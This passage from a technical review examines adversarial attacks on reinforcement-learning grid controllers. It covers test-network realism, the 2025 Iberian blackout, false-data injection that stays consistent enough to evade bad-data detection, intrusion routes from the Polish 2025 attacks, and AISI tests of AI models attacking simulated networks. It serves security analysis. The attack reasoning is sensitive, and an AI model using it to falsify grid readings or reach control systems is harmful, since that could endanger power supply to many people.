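Extra demand in a weak area strains the grid differently from the loss of a distant generator, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a grid that 35 MW of extra demand can bring down probably wouldn't survive losing a line or transformer that supplies the same area. Huang and colleagues' criticism of the Polish model may therefore apply here too. Shekari and colleagues reply, in effect, that modern grids run close to their limits and that their attacker would have to wait only about three hours for a suitable moment. Whether the criticism holds depends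 on how often real grids come that close to collapse, which can't be determined from a single test network.

In the same study, a defence that disconnects customers first where voltage is falling fastest made all the attacks much less effective without shedding more load in total. A fixed protection scheme can therefore fail against a targeted attack that a modest change to its logic would counter, though an attacker who knew about the change might look for a way around it.

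### What carries over to learned controllers

Most simulated attacks on learned controllers still use a physical model with little protection, as the 2018 appliance study did, and they produce alarming results. The later studies suggest that those results could change a great deal once researchers add the missing equipment.

They also show that replaying an old attack on a better-protected grid isn't a sufficient test. An attack optimised in Grid2Op exploits Grid2Op's rules, and may fail against real relays only because nobody designed it for them. The attacker needs a chance to adapt to the added protection. The targeted appliance attack did a lot of harm while the evenly spread one did little, and Pan and colleagues' trained adversary brought down one agent far sooner than random outages did. An adversary trained against a model with load shedding and realistic relays might find different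 lines to cut.

The analogy has limits that matter most for the reassuring results. Hijacked appliances change total demand, which changes frequency and triggers load shedding. A switching command usually leaves generation and demand almost unchanged and moves the flow onto other lines. A line may then overload while frequency hardly changes, and the frequency-based load shedding that saved Huang and colleagues' grid would not respond. A bad command to a capacitor or a solar inverter mainly changes voltage, so this load shedding may not respond to that either.

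Load shedding also weakens an appliance attack, because some of the disconnected customers own the hijacked appliances. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need at least five cycles to use up the load available for shedding, and would lose appliances in each one. A learned controller that receives false readings keeps operating after the relays have acted. It could reconnect a line too early or push voltage the wrong way during the recovery, unless an operator switched it off first.

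In other respects, a misled controller is less dangerous than the simulated attacker in the appliance studies, who could switch millions of appliances at once. The controller can take only the actions its designers allowed, usually once every few minutes, and ramp limits slow power stations' response to its commands. An attack on the controller is therefore less likely to cause a sudden imbalance between supply and demand, and more likely to move the grid gradually towards a state where an ordinary disturbance sets off the relays.

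### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, automatic disconnections turned a local voltage problem into a blackout across Spain and Portugal that left more than 50 million people without power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of technical causes. It was not a cyberattack, and ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, had already said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings pointed to one, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

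Voltage on the Spanish grid was rising that day, partly because operators had reduced exports and reconnected lines half an hour earlier to calm oscillations. This left many lines lightly loaded. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators or other equipment absorb it. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When about 500 MW of large renewable plants reduced their output shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and voltage rose further.

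ENTSO-E gives the following sequence:

- 12:32:57: 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada.
- 12:33:16: 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: 928 MW disconnects in five provinces.
- 12:33:19: The peninsula begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open.

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose and more generators disconnected, including some that should have stayed on. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel found some plants had overvoltage settings below the required level, and others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had recommended a review of these settings on the networks that connect power stations to the grid.

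Better settings might not have been enough. Spanish rules allowed 400 kV lines to reach 435 kV, and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A generator that followed the rules exactly could therefore disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some was available in shunt reactors, coils designed for this purpose, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use.

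The safeguards that worked well in the appliance simulations did not help. Load shedding activated as designed in both countries, but it could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage. It may have added to the problem, since disconnecting customers leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. In the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe either. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' N-1 calculations had shown the system to be secure throughout that morning.

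The protection model that Huang and colleagues used would also have failed to reproduce this cascade. Its 2019 settings disconnect generators for overvoltage only above 1.3 per-unit, which is 520 kV on a 400 kV grid. The Spanish limit is 435 kV, or about 1.09 per-unit, so the simulated generators would have stayed connected at voltages well above those that tripped Spanish plants. Even a detailed protection model can give the wrong answer if its settings differ from those in the field.

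Simulations of attacks on learned voltage controllers that leave out protection could therefore miss a lot of damage. In Chung and Zhang's experiments, for example, PowerGym counted the voltage violations but did not model how the connected equipment would respond.

On a single feeder, automatic disconnection might help, because rooftop solar systems raise the local voltage when they export power, and the voltage tends to fall again if some of them disconnect. Across a whole country, the same disconnections remove generation that the transmission grid needs. In the minute before the Iberian collapse, the net load on Spain's local networks rose by about 317 MW, and the panel attributes part of this to small rooftop systems that had disconnected because of high voltage. An attack on one feeder's controller would be far too small to have this effect, but an attack on the same controller across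 hundreds of feeders might be large enough.

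## How closely do the IEEE test cases and benchmark data resemble working networks?

A simulation needs a network and a record of demand. Most attack studies start from public test cases, which are sets of network data that engineers use to compare their methods. The best known are named after the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Two of the most popular date from 1962 and lack some of the numbers needed to tell whether an attack causes an overload.

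### Transmission cases from 1962

The IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus cases describe parts of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest as of February and December 1962, respectively. Rich Christie entered both into a computer in 1993. According to the University of Washington's *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case*, the data came from "a copy of a copy of a copy" of the original document, and Christie asked users to report typing errors.

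Engineers wanted such cases to test programs that solve the power flow equations. Babaeinejadsarookolaee, Christie and colleagues (2019), in *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms*, point out that many public cases were made for this purpose and are more than thirty years old. A power flow program needs each line's impedance (its resistance and reactance) and the generation and demand at one moment, but not the amount of current a line can carry before it overheats.

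*A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2023) reports that more than 9,000 papers refer to the 118-bus case. The case has no generator ramp rates, so the ramp limits that slow down a misled agent on Grid2Op's version of this network must have been added later.

Both cases also have a lot of equipment for controlling voltage. Christie wrote that the 14-bus network has "an overabundance" of it compared with systems of the 1990s. ICSEG's *IEEE 118-Bus System* lists 19 generators and 35 synchronous condensers, rotating machines that supply or absorb reactive power without generating active power. An attack that pushes voltage out of range will probably do less damage on these networks than on a modern grid with less of this equipment.

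The 39-bus case, usually called the New England test system, is a simplified, ten-generator model of that region's grid. It needed fewer repairs, and Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues could use its generator limits, costs and line limits unchanged.

### Line limits that somebody had to invent

The original 14-bus and 118-bus data contain no line limits. ICSEG quotes a statement that the limits circulating with the 118-bus case "are made up". When an attack overloads a line on either network, the computed flow has therefore exceeded a limit that somebody chose decades after the original data.

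Lipka, O'Neill and Oren (2013) set the same current limit on every line in a network, low enough to rule out the solution that would otherwise have been cheapest. That makes sense for testing optimisation software, because limits that never bind don't make the problem harder. But a real network has many kinds of line, and its designers try to avoid overloads.

For their library, PGLib, Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues estimated most of the missing limits in the IEEE cases with a formula fitted to networks that have realistic ones:

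S = V × e^(−5.0886) × (x/r)^0.4772

S is the line's limit, V its nominal voltage, x its reactance and r its resistance. The ratio x/r gives some indication of the type of conductor, and doubling it raises the limit by 39 percent. The formula leaves out the line's age, its location and the season, all of which affect a real rating. The limit is also proportional to the voltage, so a voltage that is 20 percent too high makes the limit 20 percent too high, and ICSEG describes the voltage levels in the 118-bus data as "a very rough guess".

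Suppose a line carries 80 MW, and an attacker opens a neighbouring line, raising the flow to 104 MW. If the line's limit is 100 MW, Grid2Op disconnects it after ten minutes of overload, and the 104 MW moves to other lines, which may fail in turn. If the limit is 110 MW, the line stays connected. The flows are identical in both cases until Grid2Op disconnects the line, so a 10 percent difference in an invented limit can decide whether the attack starts a cascade.

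A simulation exaggerates the damage from an attack if its line limits are too tight and hides damage if they are too generous. Benchmark designers have a reason to prefer tight limits, since an agent learns little on a grid that is never overloaded. PGLib includes versions of its networks with demand raised until lines reach their limits.

Added data can greatly change a network's behaviour. One common measure of difficulty is the gap between the cost of the best solution found and a theoretical lower bound. For the IEEE 30-bus case, the gap was 0.05 percent in an earlier public version and 18.84 percent after Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues filled in the missing limits and costs, even though the lines and buses were the same.

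### Local feeders and their demand

An IEEE working group built the 13-, 34-, 123- and 8,500-node feeders to represent different kinds of local network. Schneider, Mather and colleagues (2018) explain in *Analytic Considerations and Design Basis for the IEEE Distribution Test Feeders* that each feeder was meant for a specific analytic challenge. Researchers have since used some of them for purposes the group did not intend.

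The two smaller networks in the MAPDN voltage benchmark also began as examples for other problems. Researchers usually trace the 33-bus feeder to a 1989 paper by Baran and Wu on reducing losses by switching lines. The 141-bus feeder comes from a 2008 paper on where to install capacitors, according to *Datasets for Power System Research*.

None of the four IEEE feeders came with measured demand over time. Only the 8,500-node feeder includes the small transformers that serve customers. PowerGym adds batteries and demand profiles and lets users multiply all demand by any factor. When Fan and colleagues multiplied demand on the 123-bus feeder by 2.5, voltage violations and power losses both rose. The same attack on the same agent could therefore look minor or severe depending on the multiplier.

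The transmission cases also lack load data over time. The 118-bus data give one value for each load, for one moment in 1962, while a three-day Grid2Op scenario needs 864, one for every five minutes. The values after the first determine how often lines run near their limits and how predictable the next five minutes are.

Fan and colleagues used the IEEE feeders because utilities keep their feeders' layouts and control settings confidential. More realistic public models are appearing. PNNL, for example, has extended the 8,500-node feeder into a full-size section of a utility's network, with several substations and rooftop solar panels.

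### Synthetic transmission grids

Researchers can rarely publish results on a real American transmission grid. After the September 11 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission classified detailed grid models as critical infrastructure information and withdrew them from public release, as Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues (2026) explain in *EPIGRIDS*. Engineers have therefore built synthetic grids, which imitate the statistics of real ones without copying them. Europe has been somewhat more open, and altered snapshots of the French grid with up to 6,515 buses are public.

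The dominant method comes from Birchfield, Gegner, Xu, Shetye and Overbye. It places substations and demand using public geographic data, then adds lines until the network's statistics match those of real systems. Finally, it adjusts the network until an alternating-current power flow has a solution with acceptable voltages. *The GIST Korea Test System* (2026) lists line lengths, transformer ratios and how densely lines connect the substations among their criteria. The lines deliberately follow no real corridor, so a utility can't use an attack that finds a critical line on such a grid to decide which of its own lines to guard.

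Snodgrass and colleagues built seven synthetic cases with a different method, which uses optimisation to choose routes, and compared the two largest with the real Eastern and Western Interconnections. A bus connects to an average of 2.53 others in the real eastern network and 2.40 in the western one. The averages were 9 and 16 percent higher in their cases, but within 6 percent of the real values in cases built by Birchfield's method. Extra connections give power more routes around a lost line, which could make an attack look milder.

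A test network can match real grids statistically and still operate differently. *An Open Synthetic Test System for the Jordanian Transmission Grid* (2026) presents a network with 1.21 lines per node, almost exactly the 1.22 typical of real grids. The network's developers take such agreement as evidence that a network is plausible, "without implying operational similarity", because fuel supply, the mix of demand and exposure to disruption differ between countries.

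A realistic layout also does not guarantee N-1 security. Snodgrass and colleagues simulated the loss of every line, transformer and generating unit in their cases, one at a time. In the Eastern case, 5,208 of 132,788 outages pushed another line or transformer over its limit, and 1,039 pushed one to at least 105 percent of its limit. Much of the difference came from a single element that was already at 100.0 percent of its limit before any outage. They warn that they have not hardened these cases against outages, which matters when testing line-disconnection attacks on them.

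### Tests on New England's own model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), had access to a model much closer to a working network. Several of them work for ISO New England, the region's grid operator, whose model has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 circuit breakers. The 39-bus case represents the same region.

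Most of the 21,000 buses are short sections of conductor inside substations, with breakers between them. Shi and colleagues merged buses separated only by breakers, which left about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. The merged model has the same steady power flows as long as every breaker is in its assumed position. It cannot show what happens when a breaker fails to open or reports the wrong position.

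Their agents had to bring voltages back to between 0.95 and 1.05 per-unit. Operators worry that an agent trained on a slightly wrong model will fail on the real grid, so the researchers put errors into the line impedances during training. They did this on the IEEE 14-bus network and a synthetic 200-bus network for Illinois, but not on the New England model. They compared four training conditions:

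- an exact model
- an 8 percent error on one line
- a 20 percent error on one line
- random errors of up to 20 percent in either direction on every line

Shi and colleagues then tested all the agents on the exact model, using 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes. On the 200-bus network, the agents performed almost as well as possible under every condition and usually corrected the voltages with a single set of commands. The researchers concede that model errors may make agents somewhat worse at reducing energy losses.

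Researchers tested an agent on outages in the New England model. It performed well on 20 selected outages of one or two elements. They then tried 10 new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and the agent corrected every voltage violation in one step.

These are good results, but some of the tests may have been easy. In the 20-outage test, a score of 500 meant that the outage itself had removed the voltage violation before the agent acted. Thirty outages are also very few for a network of this size, since 3,400 branches can fail in about 5.8 million pairs.

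An agent can also achieve good voltages by moving too much equipment. On the 200-bus network, one agent moved 16 or all 17 of the available tap changers in 98 percent of 10,000 tests. It moved far fewer after the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone.

Robustness to impedance errors is weak evidence of robustness to attacks. The errors were in the training model, and nobody chose them to cause harm. During the tests, the agent still received true readings of the grid it was controlling, so it could detect a low voltage and correct it. An observation attack falsifies those readings as the agent makes its decision, in whichever direction does the most damage. The two kinds of robustness can differ, as they did for Chen and colleagues' A2C agent, which tolerated random noise far better than an attack of the same size.

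The outages were not attacks either. Shi and colleagues chose the new ones for variety and difficulty, but did not use an adversary to search for the outage this agent handled worst. In Pan and colleagues' tests, outages chosen by an adversary trained to find the worst ones were much more damaging to the PARL agent than random outages.

No agent in the study controlled a real-world power system, although the title mentions them. In the impedance tests, a second power flow model with the correct impedances stood in for the real grid. A working grid can differ from its model in ways that a 20 percent impedance error does not represent, such as a missing transformer, a late measurement or customers who respond differently to low voltage. The researchers set demand and generation levels by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads test conditions evenly over a chosen range. This method covers unusual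 conditions well, but it doesn't reproduce the order in which conditions occur on a real day.

### Does vulnerability grow with the size of the network?

Pan and colleagues expected their results to "hold in the real-world regime" because, they argued, their grids were approaching the size of real ones and other researchers were finding ways to scale up reinforcement learning.

The first reason is hard to accept for a grid of 36 substations and 59 lines. The merged New England model has almost 60 times as many branches. By Snodgrass and colleagues' criteria, real substations average between 1.7 and 3.5 buses, so 1,200 buses would correspond to roughly 340 to 700 substations. The second reason concerns whether anyone can train an agent for a large grid, not how fragile the agent would be.

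Pan and colleagues advise against comparing their test grids, which differ in demand, line limits and attackable lines as well as size. Under the trained adversary, the KAIST agent kept 20 percent of its normal survival time on the 14-substation grid and 5 percent on the 36-substation grid, but this doesn't establish that larger grids are more vulnerable.

In Chen and colleagues' voltage tests, the attack caused a larger total loss on the bigger network but a smaller loss per bus. It lowered the PPO agent's reward by 5.78 points on the six-bus network and 12.53 on the 39-bus network. But the reward adds up penalties across the network, so a larger network can lose more points. Per bus, the loss falls from 0.96 to 0.32. Li and colleagues' three voltage networks would have made a better comparison, but their main results don't include separate figures for voltage.

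Even without an attacker, a network's size is a poor guide to how fragile it is. Fan and colleagues found that the 8,500-node feeder was the most prone to voltage violations, followed by the 34-, 13- and 123-bus feeders. Chung and Zhang attacked the 123-bus feeder, the least prone of the four, although they had added solar installations to it.

The single-outage tests of Snodgrass and colleagues show no clear trend with size either. The shares below come from their counts.

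| Synthetic network | Buses | Outages causing a new overload | New overload of at least 105% | Outages cutting off part of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 250 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| Wisconsin | 1,664 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Florida | 5,658 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Texas | 7,336 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Michigan, Ohio and Indiana | 10,192 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Western | 20,758 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
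| Eastern | 78,484 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 7.3% |

The two smallest networks look worse partly because the researchers measured them against normal line ratings instead of emergency ones. The Florida, Texas and three-state networks are pieces of the Eastern one, so the table contains only four independent grids. No controller acted in these tests, so they describe the networks and not how vulnerable any policy is.

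The last column shows a problem with using survival steps on large networks, since a Grid2Op run ends if even one load is isolated. On the Eastern network, which supplies 515,000 MW, about one outage in 14 would probably end the run at once, usually because a minor 69 kV branch line had lost its only connection. A larger grid has more small loads that can be isolated, so an attacker who is allowed to open any line could cause many more "blackouts" that most customers would never notice.

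For observation attacks, the effect of size depends on how many readings the attacker can alter. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by adding up its n readings, each multiplied by a weight w. If the attacker can change every reading by up to ε, the comparison between the two actions can shift by as much as

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

More readings usually make this sum larger, unless training also makes the weights smaller. An attacker who controls ten sensors can use only ten of the terms, however large the grid is. Simulations usually assume that the attacker can alter every reading. On a larger network, that assumption is harder to believe and tends to make the simulated attack stronger.

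## Could an attacker reach the position that the experiments assume?

Attackers have broken into networks that carry grid measurements, most recently in Poland in December 2025. They used the access to disable equipment, and there is no sign that they fed false readings to a controller. In the experiments, the attacker also has advantages that a break-in may not provide, such as control of every reading at once and a copy of the policy to practise on.

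### From a sensor to the controller

Suppose a learned controller in a transmission control room needs the flow on one line. The reading would usually take this path:

1. Sensors at the substation measure the line's current and voltage.
2. A remote terminal unit (RTU) collects the readings and sends them to the control room. It also carries out the switching commands that come back.
3. A communication link delivers the readings to the SCADA system. Polish wind and solar farms often use a cellular router for this, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which Poland's national response team for computer security incidents published in January 2026.
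4. Control-room software works out which breakers are closed and then runs state estimation on all the readings. Operators use the resulting estimate to study possible failures, as a diagram in Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows.
5. The controller receives the estimated flow.

Data reaches other controllers by a shorter path. A solar inverter can act on the voltage it measures at its own terminals, and a household battery controller may read the building's meters and download weather forecasts.

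Chen and colleagues say their attack could enter "through state estimation or communication networks". In their tests, they insert the change between the simulator and the agent, which corresponds to a point between steps 4 and 5.

An attacker at that point doesn't have to get past bad-data detection, because that check has already run. But the attacker has to be inside the control room's own network. The operators' screens also still show the true state, so someone who reviews the controller's command could see that it makes no sense. If the attacker alters the reading earlier, at steps 1 to 3, the estimator may reject it or reduce its effect. If the false reading gets through, the operators see the same false state as the controller and may approve the harmful command.

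| Experiment | Where the change enters | Equivalent position in the field | What the experiment skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| False readings to voltage and topology agents (Chen and colleagues) | Between simulator and agent | Control-room network, after state estimation | Bad-data detection, operator review |
| False voltages on a feeder (Chung and Zhang) | The agent's voltage inputs | Feeder sensors or the link from them | Any plausibility check by the utility |
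| False readings to a battery agent (Broda-Milian and colleagues) | The agent's inputs | Home network, sensors or online data services | Checks by the device or data provider |
| Line disconnection (Pan and colleagues) | The simulated grid | A breaker, its RTU or the operators' command system | Interlocks, command authorisation |

### Altering every reading at once

Chen and colleagues' attack can change every input the agent receives. Their formula can limit the number of altered inputs, but their reported results come from attacks that limit the size of the changes instead.

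One benchmark agent for a 14-substation network takes 324 numbers as input. An intruder with access to the controller's input could change all of them from that one place, but doing so from the substations would require control of the equipment in all 14.

An attacker can reach many sites if the sites share the same weaknesses. The attackers in the Polish case got into at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had an internet-facing remote-access gateway that did not require a second login factor, and most used a type of RTU that still had its default login details. CERT Polska found that the attackers had at least partly automated the damage, working through the devices in order of their network addresses.

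However, the attackers only had to break these devices. The firmware they uploaded to the most common type of RTU had 240 invalid bytes where the program starts, so the device restarted endlessly. Writing firmware that keeps running and reports plausible false values would take much more work.

An attacker may not need to alter every meter reading. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated attacks on the IEEE 300-bus network in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. They could usually set one chosen part of the estimated state to a false value by altering 10 specific meters out of 1,122. However, a single false value may not be enough to change a controller's action. Chen and colleagues could have tested this with their option to limit the number of altered inputs, but they report no such test.

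### Does a small change go unnoticed?

Chen and colleagues assume that a change of up to 5 percent would escape bad-data detection, but they do not run a bad-data test. Whether such a change would go undetected depends on how accurate the meters are and how many of them measure related quantities.

Suppose a line without losses has a meter at each end, and both read 100 MW with a standard error of 1 MW. The same power must enter and leave the line, so the best estimate of the flow is the average of the two readings. An attacker raises one reading by 5 percent, to 105 MW. The estimate becomes 102.5 MW, and each reading is now 2.5 MW away from it. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the squared standard error:

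(2.5² + 2.5²) / 1² = 12.5.

With two readings and one unknown flow, accurate meters would produce a value above 6.63 only 1 percent of the time, so the test flags the data. If each meter has a standard error of 2 MW, the value is 12.5 / 4 = 3.1, and the same false reading passes.

The example leaves out the meters' ordinary random errors. With them included, the test would flag the 5 MW change about 83 percent of the time with the accurate meters and 21 percent of the time with the less accurate ones. If an attacker kept up the change for an hour, the test would run twelve times, once every five minutes. Even with the less accurate meters, it would then raise at least one flag about 94 percent of the time, if their errors were independent from one check to the next. But it would also raise a flag in about 11 percent of hours when no one had tampered with the meters, so operators might not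 take much notice of a single flag.

State estimation also weakens a change that passes. In this example, the controller receives the estimate of 102.5 MW, so the attack shifts the controller's input by 2.5 percent instead of 5. Chen and colleagues' agent received the full change.

On a large network, a test of the total discrepancy can easily miss a single false reading. The 300-bus case has 1,122 meters and about 300 unknown voltage angles, so accurate meters would give a total of around 820, and the 99 percent threshold would be about 920. An extra 12.5 would rarely push the total over that threshold. Engineers can address this by comparing each reading's discrepancy with the error they expect from that meter.

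Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker can change several readings together so that they stay consistent with the grid model. In the two-meter example, raising both readings to 105 MW gives a test statistic of zero. Distribution feeders often have too few redundant meters to detect even a single false reading.

An attacker needs to know a lot to coordinate changes like these. Liu and colleagues point out that this includes the network's current layout, which changes often with maintenance and equipment failures and is normally available only in control centres. They used a simplified power flow model that is less accurate on large networks.

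An attack designed to mislead a policy will not necessarily pass the test. Chen and colleagues' method does not check that the altered inputs still agree with one another. If it raised one end of the line to 105 MW and lowered the other to 95 MW, the statistic with the accurate meters would be 50. An attacker who altered raw measurements would have far fewer changes to choose from, so the published losses probably overstate what such an attacker could achieve at the same bound.

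The bound also excludes from the experiments some attacks that could be easier and more harmful. For example, an attacker could record all the readings on a quiet night and replay them during the evening peak. The attacker would not need to know the policy, and the replayed readings would be consistent with one another. But they would differ from the true values by far more than 5 percent, so experiments with a small bound do not cover this attack. Operators might notice it from other signs, such as demand that doesn't match the time of day.

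### Queries to the policy and time to compute

Chen and colleagues' attacker searches by querying the policy twice per input in each round, or 648 times per round for an agent with 324 inputs. In their experiments, the attack took less than half a second per time step on average.

An attacker can query the policy quickly only with a copy of it. A live controller that acts every five minutes would take 54 hours to answer 648 queries, and each answer could be a real command that changes the grid before the next query. In practice, an attacker therefore needs a copy of a grid controller's policy to have the query access that the experiments assume.

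Broda-Milian and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could reach this position, none of which requires full control of the system. The attacker could break into a backup server, persuade or trick an employee, or gain a limited account that can read files on the machine where the controller runs.

An attacker could also train an imitation of the controller on its past inputs and actions. A controller that acts every five minutes produces about 8,600 examples in a month. Intruders can stay in a network that long. CERT Polska found suspicious activity at a large Polish heat and power plant from March to July 2025 and again late that year, although it could not confirm that one group was responsible for both. But if the controller does nothing most of the time, few examples will show how it responds when the grid is under stress. In Broda-Milian and colleagues' tests, an attacker with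 an imitation also needed larger falsifications.

Half a second is fast enough to attack a controller that acts every few minutes. It could be too slow for an emergency controller, where a one-second delay can determine whether voltages recover in time.

The attacker also needs to know the true readings before changing them, because the best change to one reading depends on the others. An attacker at the controller's input receives all the readings together. An attacker spread over many substations would have to collect the readings in one place, compute the changes and send them back before the next report to SCADA, typically within a few seconds.

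Attackers could avoid this by using changes not tailored to the moment. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks are "blind" changes that require neither a model nor queries. For grid controllers, the closest equivalent in the experiments is random noise, which in most tests did much less damage than a tailored attack of the same size.

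### Why not send a command instead?

An intruder who can rewrite measurements may also be able to send commands. The remote terminal unit (RTU) that reports the flow on a line can usually also open the line's breaker, and opening it directly is simpler than misleading a neural network into doing so.

The evidence Chen and colleagues offer for their attack's realism supports this objection. They cite a demonstration by Idaho National Laboratory, reported in 2007, in which the attackers made a generator lose synchronism by manipulating its protective relays rather than by feeding false readings to a controller.

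Measurements may be less well guarded than commands. A utility may require authorisation for every switching command but accept readings from a substation without checking them. Polish network operators typically require wind and solar farms to connect through a serial link, which makes it harder to attack the operator's network from a compromised farm. But the link still has to carry measurements, and it would also carry false ones.

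False readings could also extend the attacker's reach. An intruder at one substation can open only the breakers there, but if a central controller relies on that substation's readings, false ones might make it switch equipment at other substations. This makes the attack more attractive when the controller manages a large area, although the intruder could then alter only a small share of its inputs.

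Some of a controller's inputs also come from outside the control network. Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery agent has 31 inputs, and by their description 15 of them are forecasts of weather or electricity prices. An attacker who breaks into a weather forecasting company's systems cannot open a breaker from there, so they have no direct alternative to falsifying the forecasts.

Chen and colleagues report that in one voltage test, changing only the values for customer demand and renewable generation by up to 5 percent greatly altered the agent's commands. A utility might take such values from a forecasting service. But forecasts are often wrong by more than 5 percent without any attacker, so a utility would need a controller that tolerates such errors anyway.

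Broda-Milian and colleagues add that false readings might hide the cause of an attack, but direct commands can also be hard to recognise. When attackers stopped a turbine at a smaller Polish plant in December 2025, staff first blamed contractors doing maintenance there, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026.

The objection is therefore strongest for an attacker in the control room, who may have access to every breaker on the grid. Chen and colleagues effectively place their attacker there in their experiments. The objection is weaker for an attacker who controls a single substation or an outside data feed, but the experiments rarely restrict the attacker to so few inputs.

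### Ukraine and Poland

In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened breakers through the companies' own control software. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. A year later, malware called Industroyer sent commands to breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut power to part of the city for about an hour.

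On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled the RTUs and other communication equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland, so the network operators could no longer monitor or control the sites. The farms kept generating, and the attack did not cause a blackout. CERT Polska reports that losing all of the farms' output would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time.

At two sites, the attackers also deleted essential files from protection relays, which shut the relays down. Simulations that include protection usually assume it works, but an intruder in a substation may be able to disable it first.

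At the large heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, security software blocked malware designed to destroy data. The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, got further, and its route went through a network that carries grid measurements:

- The attackers entered a wind farm's network and logged in to its cellular router.
- The router gave them access to a private mobile network that the local grid operator uses to communicate with its substations.
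- On that network they found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its default password, and through it they entered the plant's own network.
- After a week of exploring, they switched the plant's industrial controllers to "stop" and set passwords that prevented staff from restarting them.

A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down, but the staff restored them quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers had been able to move from site to site because the private network let any device connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widely used elsewhere.

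An attacker can therefore get onto a network that carries grid measurements. That access does not necessarily let the attacker alter messages between two other devices, and CERT Polska describes no attempt to do so. It also mentions no learned controllers or falsified measurements in its accounts of the attacks on the farms and the smaller plant. The attacks in Ukraine did not target a learned controller.

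Investigators disagree about who carried out the Polish attacks. CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

If the network operators had used a learned controller, the Polish attack could still have affected it, even if the attackers had not known it existed. The controller would have lost the readings from about 30 sites at once. A missing reading, or a zero in its place, is a much larger disturbance than a 5 percent change, and an agent trained on complete data might respond badly.

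### How attackers treat machine learning systems

Attackers of other machine learning systems also prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rarely use the mathematical techniques that dominate research. A gradient shows how to change each input to move a model's output in a chosen direction, and Chen and colleagues use queries to estimate it.

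Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by such an attack. They also studied a working detector of phishing websites, which could not classify roughly 9,000 pages with confidence in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

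They also criticise researchers for usually measuring the effort an attack takes by the number of queries. In a contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. For a grid attack, the human work of breaking in, learning the network's layout and finding the controller could easily take far more effort than the queries.

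This is only indirect evidence about power grids. If operators rarely use learned grid controllers, an incident database can't contain many attacks on them. Phishers want a method that takes little effort and works on many victims, whereas a state may spend months on one target. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

AI systems may also be making intrusions easier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models get when they attack small simulated networks. One test, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had failed to complete it, after getting stuck in the ordinary IT sections. According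 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts by May. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April. AISI estimates that this attack would take a person 20 hours. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the April results that a human expert would be cheaper and more reliable, but the success rate has since doubled. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. If the results carry over to real control networks, AI will make it easier to send direct commands as well as false readings, so attackers will not necessarily have more reason to target a learned controller.

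## Where do learned controllers operate on real grids, and with what authority?

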